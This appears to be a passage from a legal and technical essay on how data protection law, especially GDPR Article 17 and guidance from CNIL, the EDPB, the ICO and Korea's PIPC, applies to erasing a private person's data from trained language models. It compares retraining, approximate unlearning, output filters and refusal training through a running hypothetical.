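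In networks trained with differential privacy, the risk to every removed photograph fell. But the risk to some of the remaining photographs now exceeded the limit that the original training had guaranteed, especially after the researchers removed the most exposed photographs. Part of this may be noise, since each estimate compares only about 250 networks trained with a photograph and 250 trained without it. Still, there is no reason to expect the original guarantee to hold, because none of the three methods was designed to preserve it.

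Cohen and colleagues showed that exact deletion can expose the people whose data remains. The photographs are evidence that ordinary approximate methods can do this too, even when no attacker plans the deletions. So it is not enough for a developer to test only Anna Berger's record after her request.

### Why a person is harder to remove than a document

A publisher that wants an article removed can supply the full forget set, apart from copies and quotations, but Anna Berger can give the developer only her name and perhaps a few links. The developer has to find the other pages about her, including those that misspell her name, use her maiden name or refer only to "the treasurer", and exclude pages about other women called Anna Berger. If the developer misses one page that gives her address, the model may keep the address however well the unlearning works on the other pages.

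Looking inside the model doesn't solve this because, as Grasshoff and colleagues point out, measuring how much one training record influenced a model is still an open problem. The most developed audits plant random test strings in the data before training, which indicates how much a model leaks in general but not how much it leaks about a particular person who later requests erasure.

The pages also concern other people. A local newspaper report might name Anna Berger, her husband and the four other members of a club committee. If the developer puts the whole report in the forget set, unlearning may reduce the model's accuracy on five people who made no request. If the developer includes only the sentences about her, the model can still learn from the rest that her husband lives in Graz. The experiment with occupations and university subjects shows how poorly a method can separate two facts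 about one person, and the same problem could arise with two people in one paragraph.

Unlearning also can't stop the model from inferring facts, such as Anna Berger's town from her club or her rough age from her first name. Hu and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem for private details, since nobody can work out one person's social insurance number from another's. Their argument holds for random numbers but applies less well to postcodes and years of birth, which the researchers also generated at random but which in real life correlate with towns and names.

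The benchmarks largely avoid these difficulties. Each fictional author in TOFU comes with a single set of 20 questions. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), two other benchmarks use real people, one covering 200 celebrities and the other 100 people with Wikipedia articles. None of the three includes a case like that of a private person who appears on a few dozen scattered pages.

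Maini and colleagues are more optimistic about people whom the training data mentions only a few times. They expect most erasure requests to come from such people, and think a model could forget them without much harm to anything else. If Anna Berger appears on only one page, her request is hardly different from a publisher's. The model may also have memorised very little about her, in which case there is less to gain from removing it.

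### How output filters work

An output filter avoids this searching and retraining. A developer can add a name to the filter's blocklist in minutes and remove it if something goes wrong.

The crudest output filters block a name wherever it appears. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". It did the same with a few other names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier generated false accusations against both men. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT soon began writing the name again.

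The block matched a string of letters and could not distinguish one David Mayer from another, so it affected everyone with that name. A teacher with a David Mayer in class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the register, and a historian named David Mayer could not have used it to format a bibliography. For a common name, a single successful request could cut hundreds of people who had not asked for it out of a widely used service.

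The block also drew attention to the people it was meant to protect, as users began looking for other blocked names and speculating about the reasons. It would do little for Anna Berger if someone referred to her as the treasurer of her club and asked where she lives, because neither the question nor the answer need contain her name.

A second program can read the draft answer in context. It might let through a sentence about a violinist called Anna Berger and stop one that gives the home town of the club treasurer. This is more precise but takes more computation, since the check has to run on every relevant answer, and it will sometimes make errors. The developer also has to keep a description of the person and of what the model mustn't reveal, and may have to store her address to suppress it reliably.

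The list grows with every request. Dorna and colleagues consider methods that detect sensitive prompts impractical for this reason.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Developers can also fine-tune the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about a person. Unlike an output filter, this changes the model's weights, but the model can still keep the old information, as it does with a filter.

Hu and colleagues found this. After refusal training, their model scored 82 percent for forgetting people's years of birth. When the auditors limited its answer to possible years, so that it could no longer refuse, the score fell to 3 percent. For blood types it fell from 85 to 10 percent. Shkabrii and colleagues cite earlier research showing that fine-tuning on ordinary data can also undo refusals. A business customer might fine-tune a model this way without any wish to learn about Anna Berger.

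If a model refuses questions about a person but answers questions about similar people, a user may conclude that she asked for her data to be erased. A model never trained on data about her would probably make something up or give a general answer.

### When the weights are public

A filter works only while the developer controls the path between the model and the user. Even then it isn't secure, and Grasshoff and colleagues refer to documented cases of people bypassing such controls. But the developer can at least watch for these attempts, limit the number of queries and repair the filter.

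Someone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the filter. They can also leave out some techniques that researchers publish as unlearning, which rewrite the prompt or use a second model to adjust the probabilities before choosing each token. Hu and colleagues did not audit these methods because the original weights remain, and anyone who has them can recover the information at once. Anyone who obtained a closed model's leaked or stolen weights could do the same.

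Hutson and colleagues advise companies to use exact or certified removal for legally significant requests and filters for everyday use. This combination is sensible for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, where a filter can protect the person until the slower removal is finished. If anyone can download the model, only a change to the weights is included in the copies, and only in copies made after the change. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one can keep using and fine-tuning it.

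## What regulators tell developers to do with an erasure request

The most detailed advice on how a chatbot company should handle an erasure request comes from the French regulator CNIL, in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, a guidance sheet dated 5 January 2026. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping apply to many of the same companies but mostly concern data collection. They have no section on individual rights, so their advice on deletion is scattered through passages about other duties.

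Developers can learn from this guidance how a regulator is likely to judge their conduct, but it is not law, and a court may disagree with the regulator.

### Reading the request

Her email could concern the training files, the model or both. CNIL advises the developer to tell her how it has understood her request and what it will do about the files and the model. This matters most when the developer deletes her page from the training files but leaves the current model unchanged, because she might reasonably take "deleted" to cover both.

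When someone complains about a chatbot's answer, the developer also has to check whether the answer came from the model itself. If a business customer connected the chatbot to its own documents, and one of them contained the person's address, CNIL would direct the person to that customer. The person is unlikely to work this out alone, so the developer may have to tell them.

CNIL allows the developer to ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts that the data belongs to the person making the request. The address of the web page, a username or a photograph will often be more useful than a passport. The developer may use this extra information only to handle the request.

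### Finding her in the training files

Keyword searches of a very large text collection are slow, and a search for "Anna Berger" would also find other women with that name. CNIL suggests that the developer ask her for the addresses of the pages that mention her and keep an index of every address it has scraped, as the web archive Common Crawl does. CNIL presents this as only one option because, in its view, the GDPR does not require a developer to record each address.

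The EDPB's draft recommends, as good practice, that developers publish a searchable list of the web addresses they scraped, with the dates of collection. Before writing to the developer, Anna Berger could then check whether it had collected her club's website.

Some developers will have discarded the information they would need to identify the person requesting erasure. CNIL accepts this under Article 11, under which controllers need not collect or keep data just to identify people. For example, a developer that blurs the faces in a set of photographs does not have to keep the originals in case someone asks for erasure. If it cannot identify people in its training files, it also does not have to keep the files for later retraining. This protects privacy, but it also means that a developer can lawfully lose the ability to retrain without a person's data, which is the most reliable form of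 erasure.

### Finding her in the model

If the page turns up in the training files, CNIL recommends that the developer next check whether the model has memorised it. For generative models, it suggests drawing up an internal procedure with a list of carefully chosen prompts. The developer may also ask the person for prompts that she believes reveal her data. If the training files are gone, the developer can still design tests around the kinds of data it used.

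CNIL does not set a minimum number of prompts or say how many correct answers count as memorisation. A model may output a fact for one wording of a question but not another, so a developer could pass its own test by trying only a few prompts. Asking Anna Berger for prompts doesn't solve this, because she can only question the finished chatbot, whose filters may hide what the model contains.

A common test for whether a model processes personal data would help, and CNIL is developing one with France's cybersecurity agency and other partners. Their project, PANAME, is to produce software for this assessment. A result for the whole model might not show whether it holds a particular person's address.

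CNIL also accepts that, with current techniques, developers generally cannot find everything a model has memorised about a person unless she supplies more information. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that this could become a "dangerous loophole" if authorities interpret it too broadly. They also see a privacy argument in the developer's favour, since attacking a model to find one person's data may expose other people's. That risk seems small if the developer already has her page and only tests whether the model links her name to Graz.

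British industry groups went further, arguing that data in a model is not personal data if the developer cannot identify whom it relates to. The ICO's response to a consultation that opened in May 2024, *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, warned developers not to use Article 11 to avoid their obligations. They must assess each case, tell the person if they cannot identify her, and give her an easy way to provide more information. CNIL also expects developers to let people provide more information where possible.

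### Cleaning the training files

If she has a ground for erasure, the developer deletes her page from the training files. Under the EDPB's draft, the developer should delete sensitive data, such as information about health, if her request plausibly indicates that it falls into a prohibited category, so she would not have to prove that a forum post reveals her illness.

Deleting the page once does not keep it out of later models, because the next crawl may collect it again. The EDPB suggests an opt-out list that people can join even before their data is collected, and CNIL mentions similar "rejection lists". A list of web addresses will miss copies of the page on other sites, while a list of names would also exclude pages about other people who share Anna Berger's name. To use either list, the developer has to keep a little information about her.

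The best time to act is before training, when deletion is still cheap and complete. In paragraph 102 of its Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB listed four ways for a developer to make this easier or to deal with problems that appear later:

- wait for a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it
- offer an opt-out from the start, without requiring the reasons that Article 21 demands
- erase data on request even if none of the grounds in Article 17(1) applies
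- let people report that a model has repeated or memorised their data, and how to reproduce the result, so that the developer can assess unlearning techniques

The Opinion does not say how long the waiting period should be. The period would help Anna Berger only if she knew that the developer had collected her page, which is another reason to publish the list of sources.

For models already in use, paragraph 107 mentions output filters and measures that make erasure easier or faster than the law requires, including techniques applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data".

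If people's interests seem to outweigh a developer's legitimate interest, the developer can add safeguards to reduce the effect on those people. The two paragraphs list examples of such safeguards, which the EDPB distinguishes from measures that the GDPR requires anyway. The lists were therefore not written as instructions for complying with Article 17, although they look like them.

If the developer applies an unlearning method after Anna Berger reports that the chatbot has repeated her address, this may strengthen its case for having trained on scraped data, since even a partial reduction in risk counts in a balancing test. However, it does not establish that the developer has erased her address. If Article 17 already requires the developer to erase the address, doing so does not count as an additional safeguard.

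### Retraining, and when CNIL allows a refusal

CNIL currently recognises two main ways to act on a model that contains personal data: retraining, which it considers more effective, and filters where retraining is impossible or disproportionate. It describes unlearning as a promising field of research and leaves developers free to devise other effective methods, but gives no criteria for judging them. For the techniques, it refers readers to Shrishak's *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights* (2025). The EDPB commissioned this report from an outside expert, and it does not necessarily reflect the Board's views.

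Whether the developer has to grant a request depends on proportionality. CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm its disclosure could cause against the burden on the developer, including the computing power, staff, money and environmental cost of retraining. It gives two examples:

| | Request the developer may refuse | Request it must try to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A large language model trained on many public sources | A model for insurers trained on real cases |
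| Person | A public figure who wants to be erased from it | A claimant whose financial settlement appears in its answers |
| Result | Retraining costs so much that the developer may in principle reject the request | The developer must in principle propose solutions |

The examples differ in too many ways to show which factor is decisive. The first involves a public figure, public information and a very expensive model, while the second involves a private person, confidential information and a model that is probably cheaper to retrain. Anna Berger's case is a mix of the two because she is a private person in an expensive model. Her home town is harmless information to most readers, but if she had moved to Graz to escape a violent former husband, CNIL's reasoning would strongly support erasure.

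CNIL reaches this result by treating the right to erasure as mostly a consequence of the right to object, and a controller can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds. That reasoning does not obviously apply to people whose data the developer processed unlawfully, because Article 17 gives them a right to erasure even if they have not objected.

CNIL warns that if unlearning or re-identification techniques improve, developers will have to grant some requests they can refuse today. It does not say whether developers must then reopen requests they have already refused or can wait for people to ask again.

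### Waiting for the next model

Developers can handle erasure requests together in a periodic retraining, but the deadlines in Article 12 still apply. Suppose a developer trains a new model every June and December, and Anna Berger requests erasure on 10 January. The developer must reply by 10 February, or by 10 April if the number or complexity of requests justifies an extension. Both deadlines fall before the June retraining. CNIL says the developer may consider a filter in the meantime.

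CNIL recommends filters that apply general rules to everyone, rather than filters that rely on a list of people who have asked for erasure. For example, a filter might replace any home address in an answer with a placeholder, which would protect Anna Berger without storing her name. This works where the system doesn't need to produce personal data. A chatbot that answers questions about politicians must produce some, so its filter can't hide every name and biographical detail.

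If a filter can't rely on general rules, CNIL accepts one that uses a list of names, provided the developer keeps the list secure. The developer should also check whether the filter makes the chatbot's answers unusual enough to reveal who is on the list.

CNIL accepts filters only if the developer demonstrates that they are effective and robust, by which it means that nobody can circumvent them. Read literally, this would exclude nearly every filter now in use, since users have found ways around many of them. CNIL presumably expects only strong resistance to attack, but it does not say how strong. Filters are usually part of the chatbot and not the model, so a developer that supplies its model to other companies must also give them the means to apply a filter.

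### The EDPB on models that cannot easily forget

In its draft on scraping, the EDPB treats the difficulty of deleting data as a reason for caution before training. It lists this difficulty among the main consequences of scraping for the people concerned, and more serious consequences make it harder for a developer to rely on legitimate interest. The law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* also lists the fact that data is nearly impossible to remove among the key factors in the balancing test.

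The difficulty of removing a person's data from a trained model may justify refusing an erasure request under CNIL's guidance, but under the EDPB's draft it makes training the model harder to justify in the first place. A developer that cites the cost of retraining should therefore expect to be asked why it built a model from which it couldn't remove people's data.

The draft's most specific instructions concern sensitive data that a developer collects by accident. The EDPB borrows from *GC and Others*, in which the Court of Justice applied the ban on processing such data to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer that wants similar treatment must take precautions at each stage:

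1. Before collection, it excludes sources and categories likely to contain sensitive data.
2. After collection, it deletes any such data it finds or that people plausibly report.
3. During development, it tests the model against privacy attacks and adds output filters.
4. Once the model is in use, it monitors the answers and immediately blocks any sensitive data that appears, for example by strengthening the filter or restricting certain prompts.

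The draft places unlearning after these measures, "in the longer term". Its key sentence on unlearning is garbled ("should also be considered is necessary"), so it is unclear whether developers must use unlearning or only consider it. According to the next sentence, if algorithms can one day "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model", they may become an alternative to filters or retraining. Current approximate methods for large language models offer no such guarantee, so a developer could not yet rely on this passage to justify replacing its filter with one of them.

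These instructions would cover a page about Anna Berger's illness. Her home town is not sensitive data in this legal sense, and the draft has no equivalent procedure for it.

Lawyers at the firm Squire Patton Boggs criticised the draft on the firm's blog, Privacy World. They argue that filters do not reduce the interference with people's rights, because the data stays in the weights and the filter only hides it. A balancing test that gives credit for filters would therefore measure the developer's effort instead of the effect on people. This argument goes too far, because a filter that keeps strangers from learning Anna Berger's address does reduce disclosure, one of the harms the test considers, while it works. But the lawyers are right that the filter does not stop the developer from storing the address.

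They also object to the comparison with search engines. They argue that the Court could be flexible because a search engine can verifiably remove a result for one person on request, whereas a developer can't remove one person from a model. The contrast is less sharp than they suggest, since a delisted page normally stays in the search engine's index. Their point about verification is stronger, because anyone can search for a name to see whether a link has gone, but no single question shows that a chatbot will never reveal an address.

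In their view, the EDPB really requires a good record of diligence and should say so openly. Whether diligence is enough would affect what a claimant like Anna Berger has to prove. If it is, a developer with thorough records could defend itself even though her address was still in the model.

In *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, Hengesbaugh thought the final version was unlikely to make major changes to the structure. Reed Smith did not expect that version before the end of 2026.

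### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The ICO is more sceptical of filters than CNIL. In its consultation, developers and industry groups mainly argued that retraining a model to remove personal data was impractical or technically unfeasible, and that output filters should deal with erasure. Civil society groups answered that users could easily bypass filters. Privacy International said in its submission, summarised in *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI*, that the major models could not uphold people's rights at all.

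The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that filters "may not be sufficient" because they do not remove the data from the model. It said developers need a way to handle requests about the training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the model too. Without effective tools, it said, their processing may be unlawful. But the ICO did not name any tool that would be effective, and it reported that the industry had given it no clear and verifiable evidence of practical measures.

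British developers therefore know that a filter alone may not be enough, but they do not know which methods would be. CNIL gives more usable instructions, but they allow some personal data to stay in the model.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) takes a position closer to CNIL's. According to Baker McKenzie's *South Korea Sets AI Standard*, its guidelines of August 2025 ask companies that rely on legitimate interest to offer "feasible" ways for people to exercise their rights, explain any technical limits clearly, and filter outputs. The law firm Shin & Kim adds that, after launch, companies must provide channels for reporting harmful outputs and respond to requests in good time.

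An earlier Korean guide, which Shin & Kim date to July 2024, covers the use of public data. PPC Land's *South Korea establishes AI privacy framework with new guidelines* reports that the guide lists machine unlearning as a possible safeguard, but companies may choose a suitable combination of safeguards and consider side effects such as worse performance.

The advice is much more flexible than the Korean statute, which requires a controller that erases data to ensure that nobody can restore it. Neither guide is binding, but the IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* reports that the Commission routinely rewards companies in its enforcement orders if they can document that they followed its guidance.

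### What developers do in practice

In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* (2026), Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, defends what she describes as normal industry practice. She writes that privacy teams delete the source data wherever they store it and exclude the person from future training, fine-tuning and feedback, but do not retrain models already trained on it. She calls this the most honest answer available, because a company can guarantee and audit exclusion from future training, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough. She acknowledges that no regulator has tested this position in enforcement.

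Her argument holds only if the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model is not memorising or leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, she would consider a planned refresh of the model.

The condition about a single person excludes very few requests, because even if ten thousand people write separately, each request still comes from one person. The testing condition excludes more, but only if the company tests for the data of the person who asked. Kota says that one individual's influence is already diluted across billions of parameters. That is true of most records, but it would not help someone whose phone number the model had memorised.

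When the data comes from the web, exclusion is also harder to guarantee than Kota suggests. Although a company can prove that it dropped a particular page from the next training run, it cannot easily prove that no other page in the new dataset gives Anna Berger's address.

The large developers' public commitments, as they stood in 2025, also focused on outputs and future training:

- OpenAI's privacy policy for Europe let people ask it to remove their information from ChatGPT's output if it could not correct an error, though its request form did not guarantee removal.
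- Anthropic told users in August 2025 that if they withdrew permission to train on their chats, it would leave the chats out of future training, but that they might remain in models it had already trained.
- Meta said in April 2025 that it would honour objections from Europeans to training on their public posts.
- Google let users delete their Gemini chats, but kept chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, separately from the user's account.

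None of these commitments includes removing a person's data from the weights of an existing model. Anthropic's and Google's commitments apply only to the companies' own users, so they would not help Anna Berger, whose data came from someone else's web page.

Users may also struggle to find out what happens to their data. The Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* reports that the PIPC reviewed the privacy policies of generative AI services and found that some were vague about how long the services kept data, while others explained people's rights only in English. The regulator has since published a user guide that covers topics including how companies retain deleted chats, according to MLex's *South Korean privacy regulator issues generative AI user-data guide* (2026).

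### Writing the reply

CNIL wants developers to be open about uncertainty. In its advice on requests for access, it recommends that a developer that still has the training files confirm that it used the person's data and that the model may have memorised it. If tests found nothing but could not rule out memorisation, the developer should say so. The same candour makes sense in a reply about erasure. A reply to Anna Berger in March might say that:

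- the developer has deleted her page from its training files and will exclude it from future training
- it used the page to train the current model, which did not give her home town in tests but may still have memorised it
- a filter now blocks answers that reveal where she lives
- the model it trains in June will not use the page
- she can complain to the supervisory authority or go to court

If the developer relies on an exception to refuse, CNIL expects it to have already told people in its privacy information that their rights are restricted. A company that promises erasure in its privacy notice without mentioning models would be in a weak position if it brought up the cost of retraining for the first time in its reply to a request.

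Anna Berger may then complain to an authority. Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, expects that the authority would first ask for the developer's written assessment of its legitimate interest. The developer should therefore have recorded its reasons before she sent her request.

### Telling those who hold copies

Erasing her data from the developer's own systems does not affect copies elsewhere. Grasshoff and colleagues distinguish three situations:

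| How the developer offers the model | What the GDPR requires for other holders | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| As an online service | Nothing, because only the developer has the weights | Changing the model itself |
| As copies for particular companies | Article 19: tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | Sending very large files and getting recipients to install them |
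| As a public download | Article 17(2): take reasonable steps to inform other controllers, given the technology and cost | Finding out who has a copy |

Both provisions require the developer to pass on information, but don't give it the power to delete somebody else's copy. A recipient that uses the model for its own purposes is also a controller and must decide for itself whether Article 17 obliges it to act. Anna Berger can ask the developer under Article 19 who the recipients are and then write to them herself.

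A notice can still have legal consequences for the recipient. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB says a company using someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it unlawfully and take into account any finding by a court or authority. If the developer tells the company that it has had to erase unlawfully processed data, the company can no longer plausibly claim it didn't know.

CNIL recommends arranging in advance for erasures to reach copies of a model or dataset held by others. A developer that supplies its model to other companies can require them by contract to use only a regularly updated version. Those who share datasets can log downloads or, better, give access through an interface to a single central copy, so that one deletion takes effect for everyone. They can also use the licence to require anyone who reuses the data to act on later erasure requests.

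These arrangements largely fail when anyone can download a model. Grasshoff and colleagues cite Meta's announcement that its Llama models had been downloaded more than a billion times. A notice on the download page would reach only the people who returned to it. The researchers suggest building an update mechanism into published models, like the one in ordinary software, but anyone who holds the weights could switch it off. The Korean guidelines expect organisations that use downloaded models to watch for updates and install security patches promptly. A developer's notice would have more effect if authorities also expected these organisations to install updates that remove personal data.

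Models that other companies have built from the original are even harder to correct. Suppose a hospital downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on its own letters. If it switches to the developer's corrected version, it has to repeat the fine-tuning. If another company has since combined the hospital's model with two others, that company may not know that its model is partly built from the original developer's weights, and the developer has no reason to know that the company exists. Her address could remain in the combined model even if the developer and the hospital both followed the guidance fully.

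## Whether approximate unlearning satisfies the duty

If Anna Berger complains about a developer that altered its model instead of retraining it, the authority must decide whether the alteration counts as erasure. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed five positions: only retraining complies; unlearning complies if nothing identifiable remains; reasonable effort is enough; blocking the model's answer is enough; or unlearning is unsuited to the legal task.

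The answers differ most when many pages repeat the same fact. Suppose Anna Berger put her home address, Lindengasse 14 in Graz, on her web page to advertise flute lessons, and 39 other pages copied it. A developer scraped all 40 pages and trained a language model on them, and the model completes "Anna Berger lives at" with the full address 20 percent of the time. The developer runs the model on its own servers as a chatbot (the hosted model) and has also published the weights for download (the open-weight model). When she asks for erasure, the developer searches its training files and finds 31 of the pages, but misses the nine that misspell her name.

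### Only retraining complies

Juliussen and colleagues took the strictest view, arguing in a 2023 article quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues that full retraining was the only current unlearning method with a proven guarantee, so people could demand it under Article 17. This fits the wording of Article 17(1), which makes no exception for cost. Kolpakov, in *The AI right to unlearn*, writes that retraining after every request "would guarantee compliance", though at an astronomical cost. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* calls it debatable whether approximations would meet the standard of "complete and permanent erasure" found in some privacy laws.

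The GDPR does not use those words. The claim about proof was also too broad in 2023. Sharded training already had an exact guarantee, although nobody can apply it to a large language model after ordinary training. The main difficulty is in treating proof as a condition of compliance. Article 17 requires a result, the erasure of the person's data, and doesn't say that the controller must prove it mathematically. The Austrian authority accepted screenshots as evidence in a case about a customer file.

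Retraining also guarantees less than Kolpakov suggests. It ensures only that the deleted pages have no effect on the new model. If the developer retrains without the 31 pages it found, the model can still learn the address from the nine it missed.

For the hosted model, retraining works if the search was complete, but the old model may keep answering questions for months while the developer trains the new one. Grasshoff and colleagues add that some developers update a model continuously, so each version builds on the last. A request about an early version then affects all the later ones, and the developer would have to repeat all of that training.

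For the open-weight model, the strictest rule places the greatest burden on the developer, but her address remains in the copies people have already downloaded.

### Nothing identifiable remains

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that the law requires less than unlearning researchers try to achieve. Training on the 40 pages taught the model her address, but it also helped the model learn that a postcode follows the street in an Austrian address and that music teachers charge by the hour. These patterns do not relate to her, so she has no right to have them removed. On this view, approximate unlearning complies if nobody is reasonably likely to obtain her address from the altered weights, even if those weights differ from the ones retraining would produce.

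The most convincing reading of Article 17 is that anonymising personal data counts as erasing it, because this follows directly from the definition of personal data. The EDPB has yet to confirm this reading, but if a model holds no information about a person, there is little left for an erasure order to cover.

It is hard to show that a model retains nothing of the data it was meant to forget. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues do not think ordinary approximate methods comply, because those methods offer only empirical evidence of forgetting. That view is stricter than their own legal argument requires, because the EDPB asks whether the likelihood of obtaining someone's data is insignificant, and good tests can help answer that without a mathematical proof. Test results so far are discouraging, however. Hu and colleagues recovered postcodes from a model that had a perfect score for forgetting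 them, so a developer can't rely on a benchmark score alone.

Suppose unlearning lowers the chance that the model produces her full address from 20 percent to 1 in 100,000, while the chance for each comparable address in Graz is about 1 in 10 million. A chatbot user would see the correct address about once in 100,000 attempts and couldn't tell it from the wrong ones. But someone who has downloaded the weights can compute the probability of every address in Graz and find that hers is 100 times as likely as the others.

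The open-weight model would therefore probably fail this standard. The hosted model is more likely to meet it but could also fail, because the developer can make the same comparison on its own servers and the law takes the controller's own means into account.

### Reasonable effort

In the GDPR, the phrase "reasonable steps" comes from Article 17(2), on informing other controllers, not from the duty to erase in Article 17(1). Some computer scientists nevertheless assume that the law requires only an honest attempt at erasure. Bourtoule and colleagues, for example, describe the GDPR as requiring companies to take "reasonable steps" to achieve erasure.

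Proportionality is a better argument. Removing one address by retraining a model that millions of people use seems excessive, and CNIL accepts that a developer may sometimes refuse on grounds of cost. Hutson and colleagues propose matching the remedy to the harm, with targeted unlearning for lesser cases and destruction of the model for the worst. But their proposal covers what enforcement authorities should order, and proportionality is a stronger reason to limit the penalty than to limit her right.

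Besides cost, Grasshoff and colleagues mention that unlearning can damage a model more and more as the amount of removed data grows. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and damage that falls mainly on certain groups may conflict with the GDPR's fairness principle. But neither rule requires a developer to keep her address, and the developer could comply with both by retraining without it. If the developer objects that honouring her request would make it break another rule, its objection is therefore about the cost of retraining.

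For the hosted model, a reasonable developer would at least delete the pages it found, block the address immediately, try to remove the address from the weights and keep the pages out of the next model. Kota defends deleting the files and waiting only if tests show no memorisation. This model gives the address one time in five, so that practice would not be enough here even by Kota's standard.

The argument from effort works better for copies of the open-weight model that other companies have downloaded, because Article 17(2) requires reasonable steps. The developer might satisfy that paragraph by publishing a corrected model and a notice. It would find it harder to justify not testing for home addresses before releasing weights it couldn't recall.

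### Blocking the answer

A developer might prefer to leave the weights unchanged and block her address in the chatbot's answers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the closest match to the Court of Justice's 2019 ruling on Google, which required the company to suppress search results but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

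Supporters of the comparison could put more emphasis on the practical advantages of a filter. Unlike retraining, a filter that looks for "Lindengasse 14" near her name works regardless of which page the model learned the address from, so it covers the nine pages that the search missed. It also catches the address if the chatbot has just found it on the web, which retraining does not do.

But a search engine has a separate justification for keeping the page in its index, and the developer would need one for keeping her address in the weights. Zhang (2023) objects that language models store and process information completely differently from a search index. That difference alone should not decide the matter, since the GDPR applies to personal data in any format. A more important difference is that a search engine can delete a page from its index if an authority orders it to, whereas a developer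 may have no reliable way to delete the address from its model.

Bogen and colleagues also note that a filter may need to store the information it suppresses, so her request for erasure could create a new record of her address. Grasshoff and colleagues see little role for filters except as an emergency measure when every other option is disproportionate.

As long as it works, a filter reduces the risk that a stranger learns where she lives from the hosted model, but it does not reduce that risk for the open-weight model.

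### Unlearning as the wrong tool

Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance. They distinguish removing the influence of training data from suppressing a model's outputs, and argue that doing one does not achieve the other. A developer might delete every page that contains a certain phone number and retrain, yet the new model could still generate the number because it has learned the format of phone numbers. Or a user might give a retrained model a few facts about a person, and the model might infer her health from patterns it learned from data about similar people.

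These examples prove less about Article 17 than they seem to. If six digits of a phone number are unknown, a random guess is right once in a million attempts. A model that produces the number at that rate holds no information about the number's owner, and the right to erasure doesn't oblige anyone to make a number impossible to guess. The inference about her health could do harm, but it comes from the user's prompt and other people's data, so erasing her pages would not prevent it. Unlearning therefore can't protect everything that privacy law protects, but it might still satisfy the duty to erase.

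The argument is much stronger when Bogen and colleagues ask which data the developer should remove. If someone wants photographs of herself removed, they ask, should the developer include family photographs, or pictures in which she stands in the background? Researchers judge unlearning against a model retrained without the forget set, but the developer chooses the forget set. These invented figures show what can happen with the 40 pages:

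| What the developer does | Chance of her address | Matches retraining without the chosen pages? | Does the model still hold her address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | No | Yes |
| Unlearns the 31 pages it found, perfectly | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| Retrains without all 40 pages | 1 in 10 million | Yes | No |
| Removes the address but keeps the pages' other effects | 1 in 10 million | No | No |

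Even if the developer unlearns the 31 pages perfectly, it passes only the technical test and not the legal one, because the model still has her address from nine other pages. The comparison that the EDPB suggests for anonymity would reveal this because it leaves out all of a person's records, not only those the developer found.

Removing only the address, by contrast, leaves nothing about her in the model but fails as unlearning. A researcher could still distinguish the altered model from a retrained one, perhaps because it writes advertisements for music lessons slightly differently. Requiring the developer to remove those other effects would add work without giving her anything that Article 17 protects.

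Hutson and colleagues argue that residual influence from deleted data frustrates the aims of privacy law, even if a model meets the technical benchmark for unlearning, because people lose control over how the model represents them. This is persuasive where the remaining patterns affect the model's output about a person, but it is hard to see what control that person loses if the patterns affect only how the model writes advertisements.

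### Formal definitions of deletion

Cryptographers have tried to define deletion for any system that collects data, not only for trained models. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, start from the idea that deletion should leave no trace. They compare two worlds. In one, Anna Berger gives a company her data and later has it deleted. In the other, she never contacts the company. An observer then examines the company's memory and everything that other people have sent to it or received from it, and tries to tell which world this is. The company complies if, for every possible observer, this difference is close to zero in either direction:

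chance of answering "she was here" in the first world − chance of answering "she was here" in the second

The unlearning standard, "as if never trained", covers only the model, while this definition also covers logs, metadata and the company's communications. If the company stores files next to one another in memory, for example, deleting one may leave a gap that reveals its size, which violates the definition. A blocklist with her name on it also violates it. If the chatbot told even one user her address before she asked for erasure, no later change to the weights can bring the company into compliance, because that user knows something they would not have known if the company had never had her data. Publishing weights that contain the address has the same effect.

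Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they go further than the GDPR, which they read as requiring a company to delete data but not what it has derived from that data. That reading is too lenient, because derived information is also personal data if it relates to an identifiable person, as someone's address stored in a model's weights does. Garg and colleagues also point out that some models memorise their training data.

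They also offer a weaker version for companies that share data. A small storage company might rent space from a larger one and forward its customers' deletion requests. The small company complies if the larger one reliably deletes what it is told to. If data survives because the larger company ignored a request, the small one is not at fault. This resembles the GDPR's duty to notify recipients. The weaker version doesn't help much with the open-weight model, because nobody can assume that thousands of unknown downloaders will delete anything.

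Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that requiring deletion to leave no trace rules out any service in which people see one another's data. Nobody would post on a public bulletin board if their message had to stay secret in case they later deleted it. They also reject an earlier proposal at the other extreme that would let a company keep whatever other people had already seen. Under that proposal, the developer could keep every address it had scraped from the public web.

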